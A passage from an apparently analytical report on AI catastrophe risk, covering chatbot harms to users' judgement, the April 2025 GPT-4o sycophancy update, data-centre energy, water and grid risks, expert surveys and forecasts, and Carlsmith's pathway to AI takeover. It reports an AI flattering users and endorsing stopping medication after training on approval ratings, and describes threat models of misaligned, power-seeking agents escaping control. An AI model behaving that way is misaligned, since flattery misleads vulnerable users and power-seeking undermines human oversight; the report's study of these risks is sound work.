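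The classifications are fairly rough. Claude Opus 4.5 came within one level of a human rater's score more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a "severe" case could easily be a moderate one. The study also provides little evidence about violence because it excluded conversations in which users showed malicious intent. This exclusion was sensible for a study of whether AI weakens people's judgement, but it leaves out the users who matter most for the risk of attacks.

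Users gave a higher share of positive ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their judgement or actions than to other conversations. These conversations also became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the change may partly reflect who chose to send feedback.

### Why these figures don't show causation

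Any product with a billion users will have many who are seriously mentally ill or die by suicide. Surveys typically find that about four people in 1,000 have a psychotic disorder. At that rate, 4.8 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users would have one, nearly six times the number who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in OpenAI's weekly estimate. The global suicide rate is about nine per 100,000 people a year, so about 108,000 suicides a year would be expected among 1.2 billion people even if chatbots had no effect. ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of humanity, but some will, by coincidence, have talked to it shortly before killing themselves.

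People also choose whether and how to use a chatbot, so someone who is lonely, sleepless or becoming paranoid may spend more time talking to one because of those problems. The lawsuits are a skewed sample too, because families are more likely to sue after finding disturbing messages than kind ones, and a suicide that a chatbot helped to prevent doesn't lead to a lawsuit.

None of this shows that chatbots are harmless. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide risk by 1%, there would be nearly 1,100 more or fewer deaths a year, but the change would be nearly impossible to see in national statistics. A verdict in the Raine case wouldn't show whether ChatGPT does more harm than good overall either, because a jury would decide only whether OpenAI was responsible for one death.

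OpenAI and other companies often release a new model to some users before others. They could produce better evidence by comparing how often emergencies occur in the two groups. Following users outside the app would require health records, which raises privacy problems, but even comparing the two groups' later conversations would be more informative than a single percentage.

### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

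One change to a popular chatbot can affect all its users at almost the same time. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. People soon noticed that the model had become excessively flattering. It praised bad business ideas and supported decisions to stop taking medication. On 28 April, OpenAI began withdrawing the update and restored an earlier version.

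OpenAI later explained that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward in training, which weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Some testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the formal tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good.

This is a small real-world example of a proxy objective going wrong. User approval is easy to measure and usually reflects good service, but it can also reward a chatbot for telling people what they want to hear. The higher ratings that Sharma and colleagues later found are consistent with this explanation.

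OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because the flattery was obvious and the company still had the old model. If a chatbot became more agreeable only in long, private conversations, the change might go unnoticed for much longer. Withdrawing the update didn't remove the underlying problem. The Decoder quotes an OpenAI developer who later called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", and several lawsuits concern versions of the same model.

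A popular model can also be hard to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a friend, and the company quickly brought the old model back for paying customers. OpenAI remained in control of the model, but users' attachment to it made that control harder to use.

### From scattered harm to catastrophe

When many people share one chatbot model, a steady level of harm can turn into a rare disaster, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a different chatbot with 1.2 million users, and each has a 1% chance every year of releasing an update that leads to 100 deaths. About ten companies would do so in a typical year, causing around 1,000 deaths. Now suppose one company serves all 1.2 billion users and has the same 1% chance of a bad update, which would lead to 100,000 deaths. The average is still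 1,000 deaths a year, but all the deaths occur in about one year in a hundred.

Such a disaster might not look like a single event. If 100,000 extra suicides were spread across the world over a year, the global total would rise by about 14%. Official statistics would show the rise, but many countries publish theirs a year or more late. If someone identified the cause, the company could withdraw the update, so this would be a catastrophe without lasting loss of control over the model.

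Organised violence seems less likely to arise in this way. The reported delusions were mostly personal, with each user fearing a different relative, neighbour or agency. Thousands of people with unrelated fears would not form an army, although they could overwhelm the police and emergency services. A model would be much more dangerous if it convinced many users that they had the same enemy, or gave them the same reason to act on a particular day. The cases and usage studies described here contain no evidence of this.

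Chatbots could also contribute to catastrophic harm by misleading one very powerful person. Sharma and colleagues note that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. A leader who used a chatbot to test suspicions about a rival state could receive the same flattering agreement as any other user. Leaders usually have advisers who can object, and no public case shows a chatbot leading a head of government into a dangerous decision. But powerful people have often surrounded themselves with flatterers, and a leader's private conversations with a chatbot would be less visible to advisers than a meeting.

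## Measurements of the energy, water and materials that AI consumes

AI could deplete resources that people depend on in two ways. An AI system could consume them against its operators' wishes, as the pumping system did in the aquifer example. Or people could build so many data centres that power grids, water supplies or the climate couldn't cope, even if every AI system followed its operators' instructions. Evidence on the first possibility comes mostly from theory and simulations, but researchers can measure the second. The growth they have measured comes from machines that companies chose to buy and switch on, so it isn't clear that it involves any loss of control.

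### Electricity use worldwide

The most widely used figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data centres' electricity use in 2025 at 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billions of kilowatt-hours), up 17% in a year. The world used 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres accounted for about 1.7% of the total.

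AI accounts for only part of data centres' electricity use, because they also store files, run websites and process payments. The IEA tracks "AI-focused" data centres, which have large numbers of specialised chips. Their electricity use grew by 50% in 2025, and the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) projects that it will more than triple by 2030, to 465 TWh. That implies roughly 150 TWh in 2025, or about 0.5% of the world's electricity. This figure only approximates AI's use, since these sites do other work too and some AI runs in ordinary data centres.

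In April 2026, the IEA projected that all data centres would use 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand. By November its figure was about 1,000 TWh, according to *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026). *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (Euronews, 2026) notes that this figure comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies. In the April projections, data centres account for slightly less than a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030. Other causes include industry, air conditioning and electric vehicles.

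Estimates of current use differ too. IANS's *Data center electricity demand to grow nearly 26 pc globally in 2026* (2026) gives an estimate of 447 TWh for 2025, rising 26% to 565 TWh in 2026. The IEA's April projection implies growth of only about 14% a year. If growth stayed at 26%, data centres would use more than 1,400 TWh in 2030. The IEA considers such rapid growth less likely in the near term because chips, turbines and grid connections are scarce.

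### Where demand is concentrated

Data centres use a much larger share of electricity in some places than they do worldwide. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated in 2024 that data centres had used 176 TWh in the United States in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. It projected that they would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, or 6.7 to 12%. In some of the states and metropolitan areas where data centres cluster, they account for 20 to 30% of electricity demand, according to the IEA. In Ireland, they used 17% of the electricity in 2022, and TechYes reproduces a forecast that this could reach nearly a third by 2026. Ireland's statistics office put the share at 22% in 2024.

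Requests for new connections are larger still. In Texas, the queue of large users waiting to connect grew from 63 gigawatts (GW) in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, compared with the state's record peak demand of 85 GW. About three-quarters of the original queue were data centres. In the UK, 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, which is 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand (IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*). But developers will never build many of these projects, and those they build often use less power than they requested, so the queues are better evidence of competition for grid connections than of future demand.

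### How earlier forecasts fared

Forecasts of computers' electricity use have often been wrong. In 1999, a *Forbes* article predicted that half of the US grid would power the digital economy within a decade, which was far too high. In 2007, the US Environmental Protection Agency forecast that the country's data centres would use more than 100 TWh in 2011, but they used only about 70 TWh even in 2014. Berkeley Lab researchers' 2016 forecast was too low. They expected data centres to use about 73 TWh in 2020, but use passed that level in 2018 and was more than twice as high by 2023.

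In January 2024 the IEA forecast that data centres and cryptocurrency mining together would use from about 620 to more than 1,000 TWh in 2026. The actual total will probably fall in the lower half of that range. The agency's next forecast, *Energy demand from AI*, projected 945 TWh for data centres alone in 2030, and growth in 2025 was in line with that.

The IEA now bases its projections on expected server shipments. This should help with projections a few years ahead, since a new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation. Later figures are much less certain. The agency's 2025 scenarios for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 TWh.

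### From one query to a year's total

In 2025, Google reported that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), and OpenAI's chief executive gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query. The annual total is

energy per query × queries per day × 365

ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. At 0.34 Wh each, that is 850 million Wh a day, or 0.31 TWh a year. This is less than a thousandth of the electricity that data centres use.

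The IEA makes a similar calculation for 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, and assumes a generous 1 Wh for each. It also estimates that an agent reasoning through a multi-step task uses about 50 Wh, 1,000 times as much as a short answer from a medium-sized model. The table extends the calculation to such agents.

| What people do 10 billion times a day | Electricity per year |
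|---|---|
| Send a text prompt at 0.24 Wh | 0.9 TWh |
| Send a mixture of queries averaging 1 Wh | 3.7 TWh |
| Give one task in ten to an agent at 50 Wh, with the rest at 1 Wh | 21.5 TWh |
| Give every task to an agent at 50 Wh | 183 TWh |

The figure in the last row is more than a third of all the electricity that data centres used in 2025, even though the agent estimate covers only the main chips and leaves out cooling. A single chatbot question uses very little energy, but this is almost useless for predicting AI's total use, which depends mainly on how many long tasks people give to agents, how much video they generate, and how much training new models need. None of the companies that published a figure per query has said how it will divide its planned capacity among these uses.

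### The rebound effect

Greater efficiency doesn't always reduce total energy use, because it also makes a service cheaper and people then use more of it. This is called the rebound effect. Suppose the energy needed for each AI task halves. If people run 50% more tasks as a result, total use falls by a quarter instead of half. If they run three times as many, total use rises by half. The economist William Stanley Jevons described this second case in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

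The IEA says that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If the mix of tasks had stayed the same, the number of tasks would have had to grow at least fifteenfold. Major providers reported only three times as many users and five times as much revenue, so much of the growth in electricity use probably came from heavier use and more demanding tasks, though companies may also have installed machines ahead of demand.

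This doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth. People might have used AI much more anyway, because the models improved. Electricity is also a small part of AI's cost. According to the IEA, building an advanced data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt. Supplying one kilowatt continuously for five years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,500. Saving electricity alone would therefore barely affect the price of AI. But many efficiency improvements also let each chip do more work, which lowers the price a lot.

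The history of data centres before modern AI is evidence that a rebound in energy use is not inevitable when computing becomes more efficient. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the amount of computing in the world's data centres grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only 6%. Part of this efficiency gain came from moving work out of small, wasteful server rooms, which companies can do only once. Chips are still becoming 30 to 40% more efficient each year, but the IEA says this improvement is slowing. People's time also used to limit how much computing they could use, whereas an AI agent can run all night without anyone waiting for an answer.

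### Water, emissions and materials

Data centres use water directly for cooling and indirectly through the power stations that supply them. In its 2025 report on AI, the IEA estimated that they consume about 560 billion litres a year in total, and that this would rise to 1,200 billion in 2030. Current consumption is equal to around 0.01% of the roughly four million billion litres of fresh water that humanity withdraws each year.

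Estimates of water use are less certain than those for electricity. Berkeley Lab estimated that US data centres alone consumed 66 billion litres directly in 2023 and about 800 billion indirectly, more than the IEA's figure for the whole world. The gap is largely because Berkeley Lab counted evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Direct use matters more to a town with a limited supply. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Operators can reduce direct use with cooling systems that recirculate water or do without it, although these often need more electricity.

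Kitson reports that the IEA expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70% by 2030. Since their electricity use roughly doubles, each unit of electricity would produce about 15% less carbon dioxide than it does now. The mix of energy sources varies greatly by region. Natural gas is set to provide around 60% of the electricity for large US data centres in 2030, and coal nearly half for AI data centres in China. In the European Union, renewables should provide about 70%. Under the IEA's April projections, data centres' worldwide emissions reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or around 2% of the electricity sector's emissions.

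AI's indirect effects on energy use could be larger than data centres' own use. The IEA estimates that known uses of AI, such as tuning industrial processes, could save 3% of the energy consumers use worldwide by 2035, if companies overcame the barriers to adopting them. Data centres would use less than 1% in 2030. But economic growth driven by AI could raise energy demand by 1 to 4%, so AI could either raise or lower energy use overall.

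So far, shortages of materials have mostly slowed AI down. Memory for AI chips takes three times as much factory capacity as ordinary memory. The IEA says memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, and the shortage could last until late 2027. Helium, which cools the machines that make chips, became scarce when war damaged production in Qatar, the source of about a third of the world's supply. Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver* reports concern that a few suppliers control critical minerals. The IEA's 2025 report estimated that in 2030 data centres would need copper equal to about 2% of current world demand, and gallium equal to more than 10%. Gallium is a metal used in power electronics and refined almost entirely in China.

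### Data centres that disconnect all at once

Grid operators have to keep supply and demand almost exactly equal from second to second. If a lot of demand suddenly disappears, voltage and frequency rise, which can damage equipment or trigger protective systems that disconnect power stations.

This kind of sudden loss happened in northern Virginia in July 2024. A fault on a high-voltage line caused a series of brief voltage dips, and about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared. Data Center Frontier's *Why NERC Now Sees AI Data Centers as Grid Actors* explains that the data centres' own controls, rather than the utilities' equipment, had disconnected them by switching them to backup power. Voltage rose to 7% above its normal level, and operators had to act to restore normal conditions (EEPower's *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*). There was no blackout, according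 to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

Data centre owners sensibly set their controls to switch to batteries early, because switching costs almost nothing and losing power to the servers is very expensive. Power Magazine argues that companies then copied the same designs from site to site, which made many sites disconnect together. It reports two further losses of more than 1 GW in 2025. Perrow's theory of normal accidents would predict this sort of failure.

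The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, has been analysing such events since 2022. Planning studies had not predicted them, according to NERC's *Level 3 Alert* (2026). Grid companies told NERC what they were doing about the risk, and NERC concluded that they generally lacked adequate procedures. In May 2026 it issued the alert, its most serious kind, which lists seven actions for companies to take by 3 August (The Electricity Forum's *NERC Level 3 Alert Raises Urgency on Data Centers*). NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) sets December 2026 as the target for approving a binding standard.

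During AI training, thousands of chips start and stop calculating together, so a data centre's server load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second. Batteries can smooth out these swings, and the IEA thinks data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

Many US developers plan to build their own gas plants because a grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of such plants to power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States. These plants need 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses, because they have no grid to draw on if a generator fails. Developers have begun clearing land or building at about a fifth of the projects. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and a new turbine can take around five years to arrive.

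### Is anyone in control of the build-out?

The argument that this is a passive loss of control starts from competition. An AI company that builds less than its rivals risks losing customers, and a country that restricts data centres risks losing the industry to other countries. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and planned to increase this by about 75% in 2026. At least 37 US states offer data centres tax incentives, according to the IEA, and the EU aims to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 but has since invited applications again. No company or government chooses the worldwide total, and each has a reason to add to it, much as each agent did in the simulated energy reserve.

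Regulators' control over AI's use of power also has weaknesses. Companies disclose little to planners about what their data centres do. A company can build a data centre in two or three years, but new power lines and plants often take much longer, so the servers may already be running by the time regulators see that a region is short of power.

Many people can and do limit the building of data centres. Alberta's grid operator capped new connections at 1.2 GW after receiving requests for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand. Ireland's grid operator largely stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin. In the second quarter of 2025, opponents and officials blocked or delayed 20 US projects worth $98 billion. China's president has warned against overinvestment, and developers in China have cancelled many projects. Investors may also impose limits, because companies increasingly have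 to borrow to keep building.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. Opponents of data centres won nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

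These votes are strong evidence that communities can control what companies build nearby, but weaker evidence that they can control the total amount built, because a developer that loses in one town can try another. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that 93 large "AI factories" have a projected capacity of about 50 GW. Prices are also an imperfect limit, because households and other businesses share the costs that data centres add. The independent monitor of the largest US grid region attributed about $9.3 billion of one year's capacity costs to data centres.

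The AI build-out is not a loss of control under the strict definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because people decide what to build and can still stop without intolerable harm. Under Chin and colleagues' looser definition, a region that wants cheap power or lower emissions may already have lost some control over those goals. The same is true of regions with growing traffic or heavy industry, so AI is not yet a special case. It would become one if people relied on AI so heavily that they could no longer turn much of it off without intolerable harm.

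### What a catastrophe by this route would require

A blackout is the most plausible way for the build-out to cause a catastrophe soon. Losses would reach $1 billion if about 4 GW of demand went unmet for a day, at $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the lower value in Stix and colleagues' blackout estimate. The known data-centre disconnections were not far below 4 GW, but the sites switched to backup power and nobody else lost supply. To cause a catastrophe, a disconnection would also have to knock out power stations and leave homes and hospitals without electricity.

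Spain and Portugal had a blackout of this general kind in April 2025. Rising voltage made generators disconnect one after another, and tens of millions of people lost power for much of a day. Data centres did not cause it. A Spanish employers' group put the cost at €1.6 billion, so even a short national blackout can pass the billion-dollar threshold. A shortage during extreme weather could be deadlier. Texas attributed 246 deaths to a winter storm in February 2021, when millions of homes lost power after gas supplies and power plants froze.

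A worldwide electricity shortage is much less likely. If data centres' electricity use kept growing at 14% a year and the world's at 3.5%, data centres would use a quarter of the world's electricity in about 27 years. If their use grew at 26% a year, it would take about 13 years. Governments and markets would have time to react in either case, and data centres already use a similar share of electricity in a few regions. A water catastrophe would also have to be local. It could happen, for example, if a city with small reserves committed water to data centres before a long drought.

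Climate damage is harder to classify. By the usual scientific rule of thumb, one year's emissions of 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 0.0002°C. But the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne causes $190 of damage, which would put the total at about $66 billion. This is far above the billion-dollar threshold, although the damage would be spread across the world and over centuries. Nearly every large industry would count as a catastrophe by this measure, so the threshold doesn't work well for harm this diffuse.

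In an emergency, a grid operator may be able to protect homes by cutting off data centres first. A 2025 Texas law requires new data centres above a certain size to be ready for this. Cutting them off does little harm while most of their computing can be delayed for a few hours. It would do far more harm if the same data centres were running hospitals, water systems or the grid itself.

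## Expert surveys, forecasts and risk estimates

No loss of control over AI has yet led to a catastrophe, so researchers have had to ask experts to estimate the probability. The answers vary widely, partly because people use "AI catastrophe" to mean anything from a billion-dollar blackout to human extinction.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), from the research group AI Impacts. In autumn 2023, the group questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. About 15% of those contacted took part. Some respondents gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which would be an existential catastrophe. Each of them answered one of three versions of the question.

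| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Median | Mean | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 5% | 16.2% | 1,321 |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 10% | 19.4% | 661 |
| "Future AI advances" | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 655 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. For the version of the question in the top row, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

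The top two rows show how much wording matters. Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable. Yet the median doubled when the question mentioned control, perhaps because this gave people a specific story to imagine. The means differ by only about three points, so part of the jump may come from people choosing round numbers such as 5% and 10%.

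Survey results also depend on who answers. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median answer in the 40 to 60% range to a nearly identical question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to who chose to attend, small changes in the question and the two years of AI progress in between. Self-selection could also have affected the AI Impacts survey, since 85% of those invited did not take part.

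AI researchers are not necessarily experts on AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the core ideas of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities. This could mean the arguments are convincing, or that people who are already worried spend more time on them.

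These results are mostly of historical interest because they predate nearly all of the AI agents discussed in this report. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. For lesser harms, the 2023 survey asked only how much concern they deserved. For example, 79% of respondents thought AI manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern.

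### Forecasts of smaller and larger disasters

Forecasting tournaments separate catastrophe from extinction more clearly. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 169 people, according to Hadshar. About half were experts and the rest were "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of forecasting world events. The median expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within some five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The superforecasters gave about 2% and 0.4%.

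The institute now runs a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, similar to the aquifer example.

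The panel thought a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity was far less likely. The table shows the experts' medians alongside forecasts by four leading AI models, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Who forecast an AI catastrophe killing 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, assuming slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
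| Experts, with no assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, assuming rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI models (median of four) | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Experts considered the smaller event about 30 times as likely as the larger one to happen by 2050. But the smaller event requires only 50 deaths, the same threshold as in California's law, so the 62% isn't an estimate of the chance of mass deaths.

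Combining the rows for slow and rapid progress into one estimate requires knowing how likely each kind of progress is, and the panel's published figures are an unreliable guide to that. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute reported one result as the chance of rapid progress, when it had asked what share of the panel would later describe progress as rapid.

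AI models now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to find out how well this skill carries over to unusual questions. The four models also disagreed, putting the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 between 1.5% and 7.5%. They learned from human writing about AI risk, so their agreement with human experts is only weak evidence that the experts' estimates are right.

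### The 2026 MIT study

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked about a shorter period and got much higher numbers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 specialists in AI risk between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can revise their answers. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 20% took part. The team recruited others through channels such as a public sign-up form.

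Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24 kinds. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage in areas such as democracy and privacy. They did this once assuming that institutions took no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they took "pragmatic" and cost-effective ones. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks.

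| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as manipulation or copying itself | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

With no new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining these figures because the risks overlap. For 18 risks of 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same disaster.

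These numbers are hard to reconcile with the forecasting panel's. The panel's experts placed only about a quarter of their 62% probability before 2031, which implies roughly a 16% chance by then of an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The MIT study's experts gave higher probabilities to single categories of risk, even though their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times as high.

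Some of the gap comes from the methods. Saeri and colleagues reported means, which a few high answers can raise. They also counted slow or intangible harm, which might not qualify as an "event". The estimated chance of catastrophe from environmental harm was still 12% even with pragmatic measures, and such diffuse harm can pass $100 billion without any single disaster. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The study is therefore better evidence of which risks specialists consider most serious than of how likely a catastrophe is by 2030.

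### The warnings of autumn 2026

In September 2026, several people who build AI warned publicly that it could soon become uncontrollable. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10% (Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimated the chance of extinction to be at least 10% and called that figure "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*).

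Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This would be a catastrophe, but people might recover from it. He gave the warning after OpenAI disclosed an intrusion at Hugging Face, which involved about 700 agents, according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026).

According to Forbes Australia, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, spoke in November of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" but gave no number. He was concerned that training rewards high scores instead of real helpfulness, which is the same proxy problem, but here the feared result is a takeover.

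These are individual judgements, as are the earlier estimates of "doom" listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which range from less than 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Their definitions of doom also vary. In 2023, Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 46% chance that humanity would somehow ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but people often quote only the larger number. Similarly, the Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei as giving a 25% chance of extinction, but he told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

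Larger groups have also expressed concern without giving probabilities. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes a real risk that AI development will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, only 35% thought slower progress would be better for humanity. The difference suggests that opinion has shifted, although the two surveys asked different questions.

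Some people suspect that warnings about AI risk have a commercial motive. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) notes that AI companies may want to emphasise how powerful their technology is before selling shares to the public. This might explain some statements by executives, but it doesn't easily explain why Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A warning may also be true even if the person giving it has a commercial motive.

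### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known sceptical case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, but over decades. A new model can be released suddenly, but organisations need years to redesign their work around it. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because regulators and customers will demand evidence that a system is reliable.

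Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. A very capable system can do little harm if people limit what it can reach, and engineers already know many ways to do this, including audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic stops. They argue that a system that misunderstood its goals badly enough to cause a disaster would fail at smaller tasks first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important.

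The break-ins of 2026 support part of this argument, because closing a network connection, which is an ordinary control, would have stopped the Claude models. But they show that capable companies sometimes fail to apply controls they know about. People also cannot count on early failures as a warning, because the aquifer system would have passed any test based on cost and daily supply.

The argument is also mainly about a takeover by superintelligent AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want society to become more resilient because normal technologies can still cause catastrophes. They later wrote a joint essay with some of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast progress. The two groups have very different views of superintelligence, but they agreed that AI should not yet control critical systems, a precaution against lesser disasters.

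### Misuse and present harms

Other sceptics worry more about people who use AI as a weapon. The journalist Carl Franzen argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that if one did attack, people could fight back with other AI systems on their side (Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). He thinks people are much more likely to use AI to oppress or kill one another.

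His first claim has little support, because someone can be very intelligent and still not care about others. It also doesn't apply to systems short of superintelligence, which could cause a disaster without understanding what they were doing. His second claim is stronger, since defenders will have capable AI too. It would fail if the defending systems came from the same supplier and had the same flaw. The experts in the MIT study did rate weapons and cyberattacks as more likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe, but only by a few percentage points. Many safeguards, such as better cybersecurity, would help against both.

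Another objection is that talk of extreme risks distracts from harm that is already happening. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known critique of language models, wrote that people warning about hypothetical future minds were ignoring the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. Attention is limited, and a company may prefer questions about extinction to questions about its current products. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that existential risk gets more media hype than its likelihood justifies.

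Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms, in experiments published in 2025 with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. The experiments are good evidence of the public's immediate reactions, but they don't show how governments divide their money and staff, where the two concerns may compete more directly. Catastrophes short of superintelligence are also hard to place on either side of this dispute, because many would be larger versions of present harms, such as those from unsafe chatbots or badly supervised agents.

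### Multiplying the steps of a pathway

Some researchers try to make such disagreements more precise by dividing a scenario into steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps pathways from hazard to harm for six risks, including sudden and gradual loss of control, but doesn't assign probabilities. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* assigns a probability to each step in a scenario covering the period to 2070. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

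| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI agents able to plan and seek power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still seem attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Misaligned agents seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
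| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%. For disasters short of a takeover, the fourth row matters more than the total, which people usually quote. By his original estimates, a trillion-dollar catastrophe was nearly three times as likely as an existential one.

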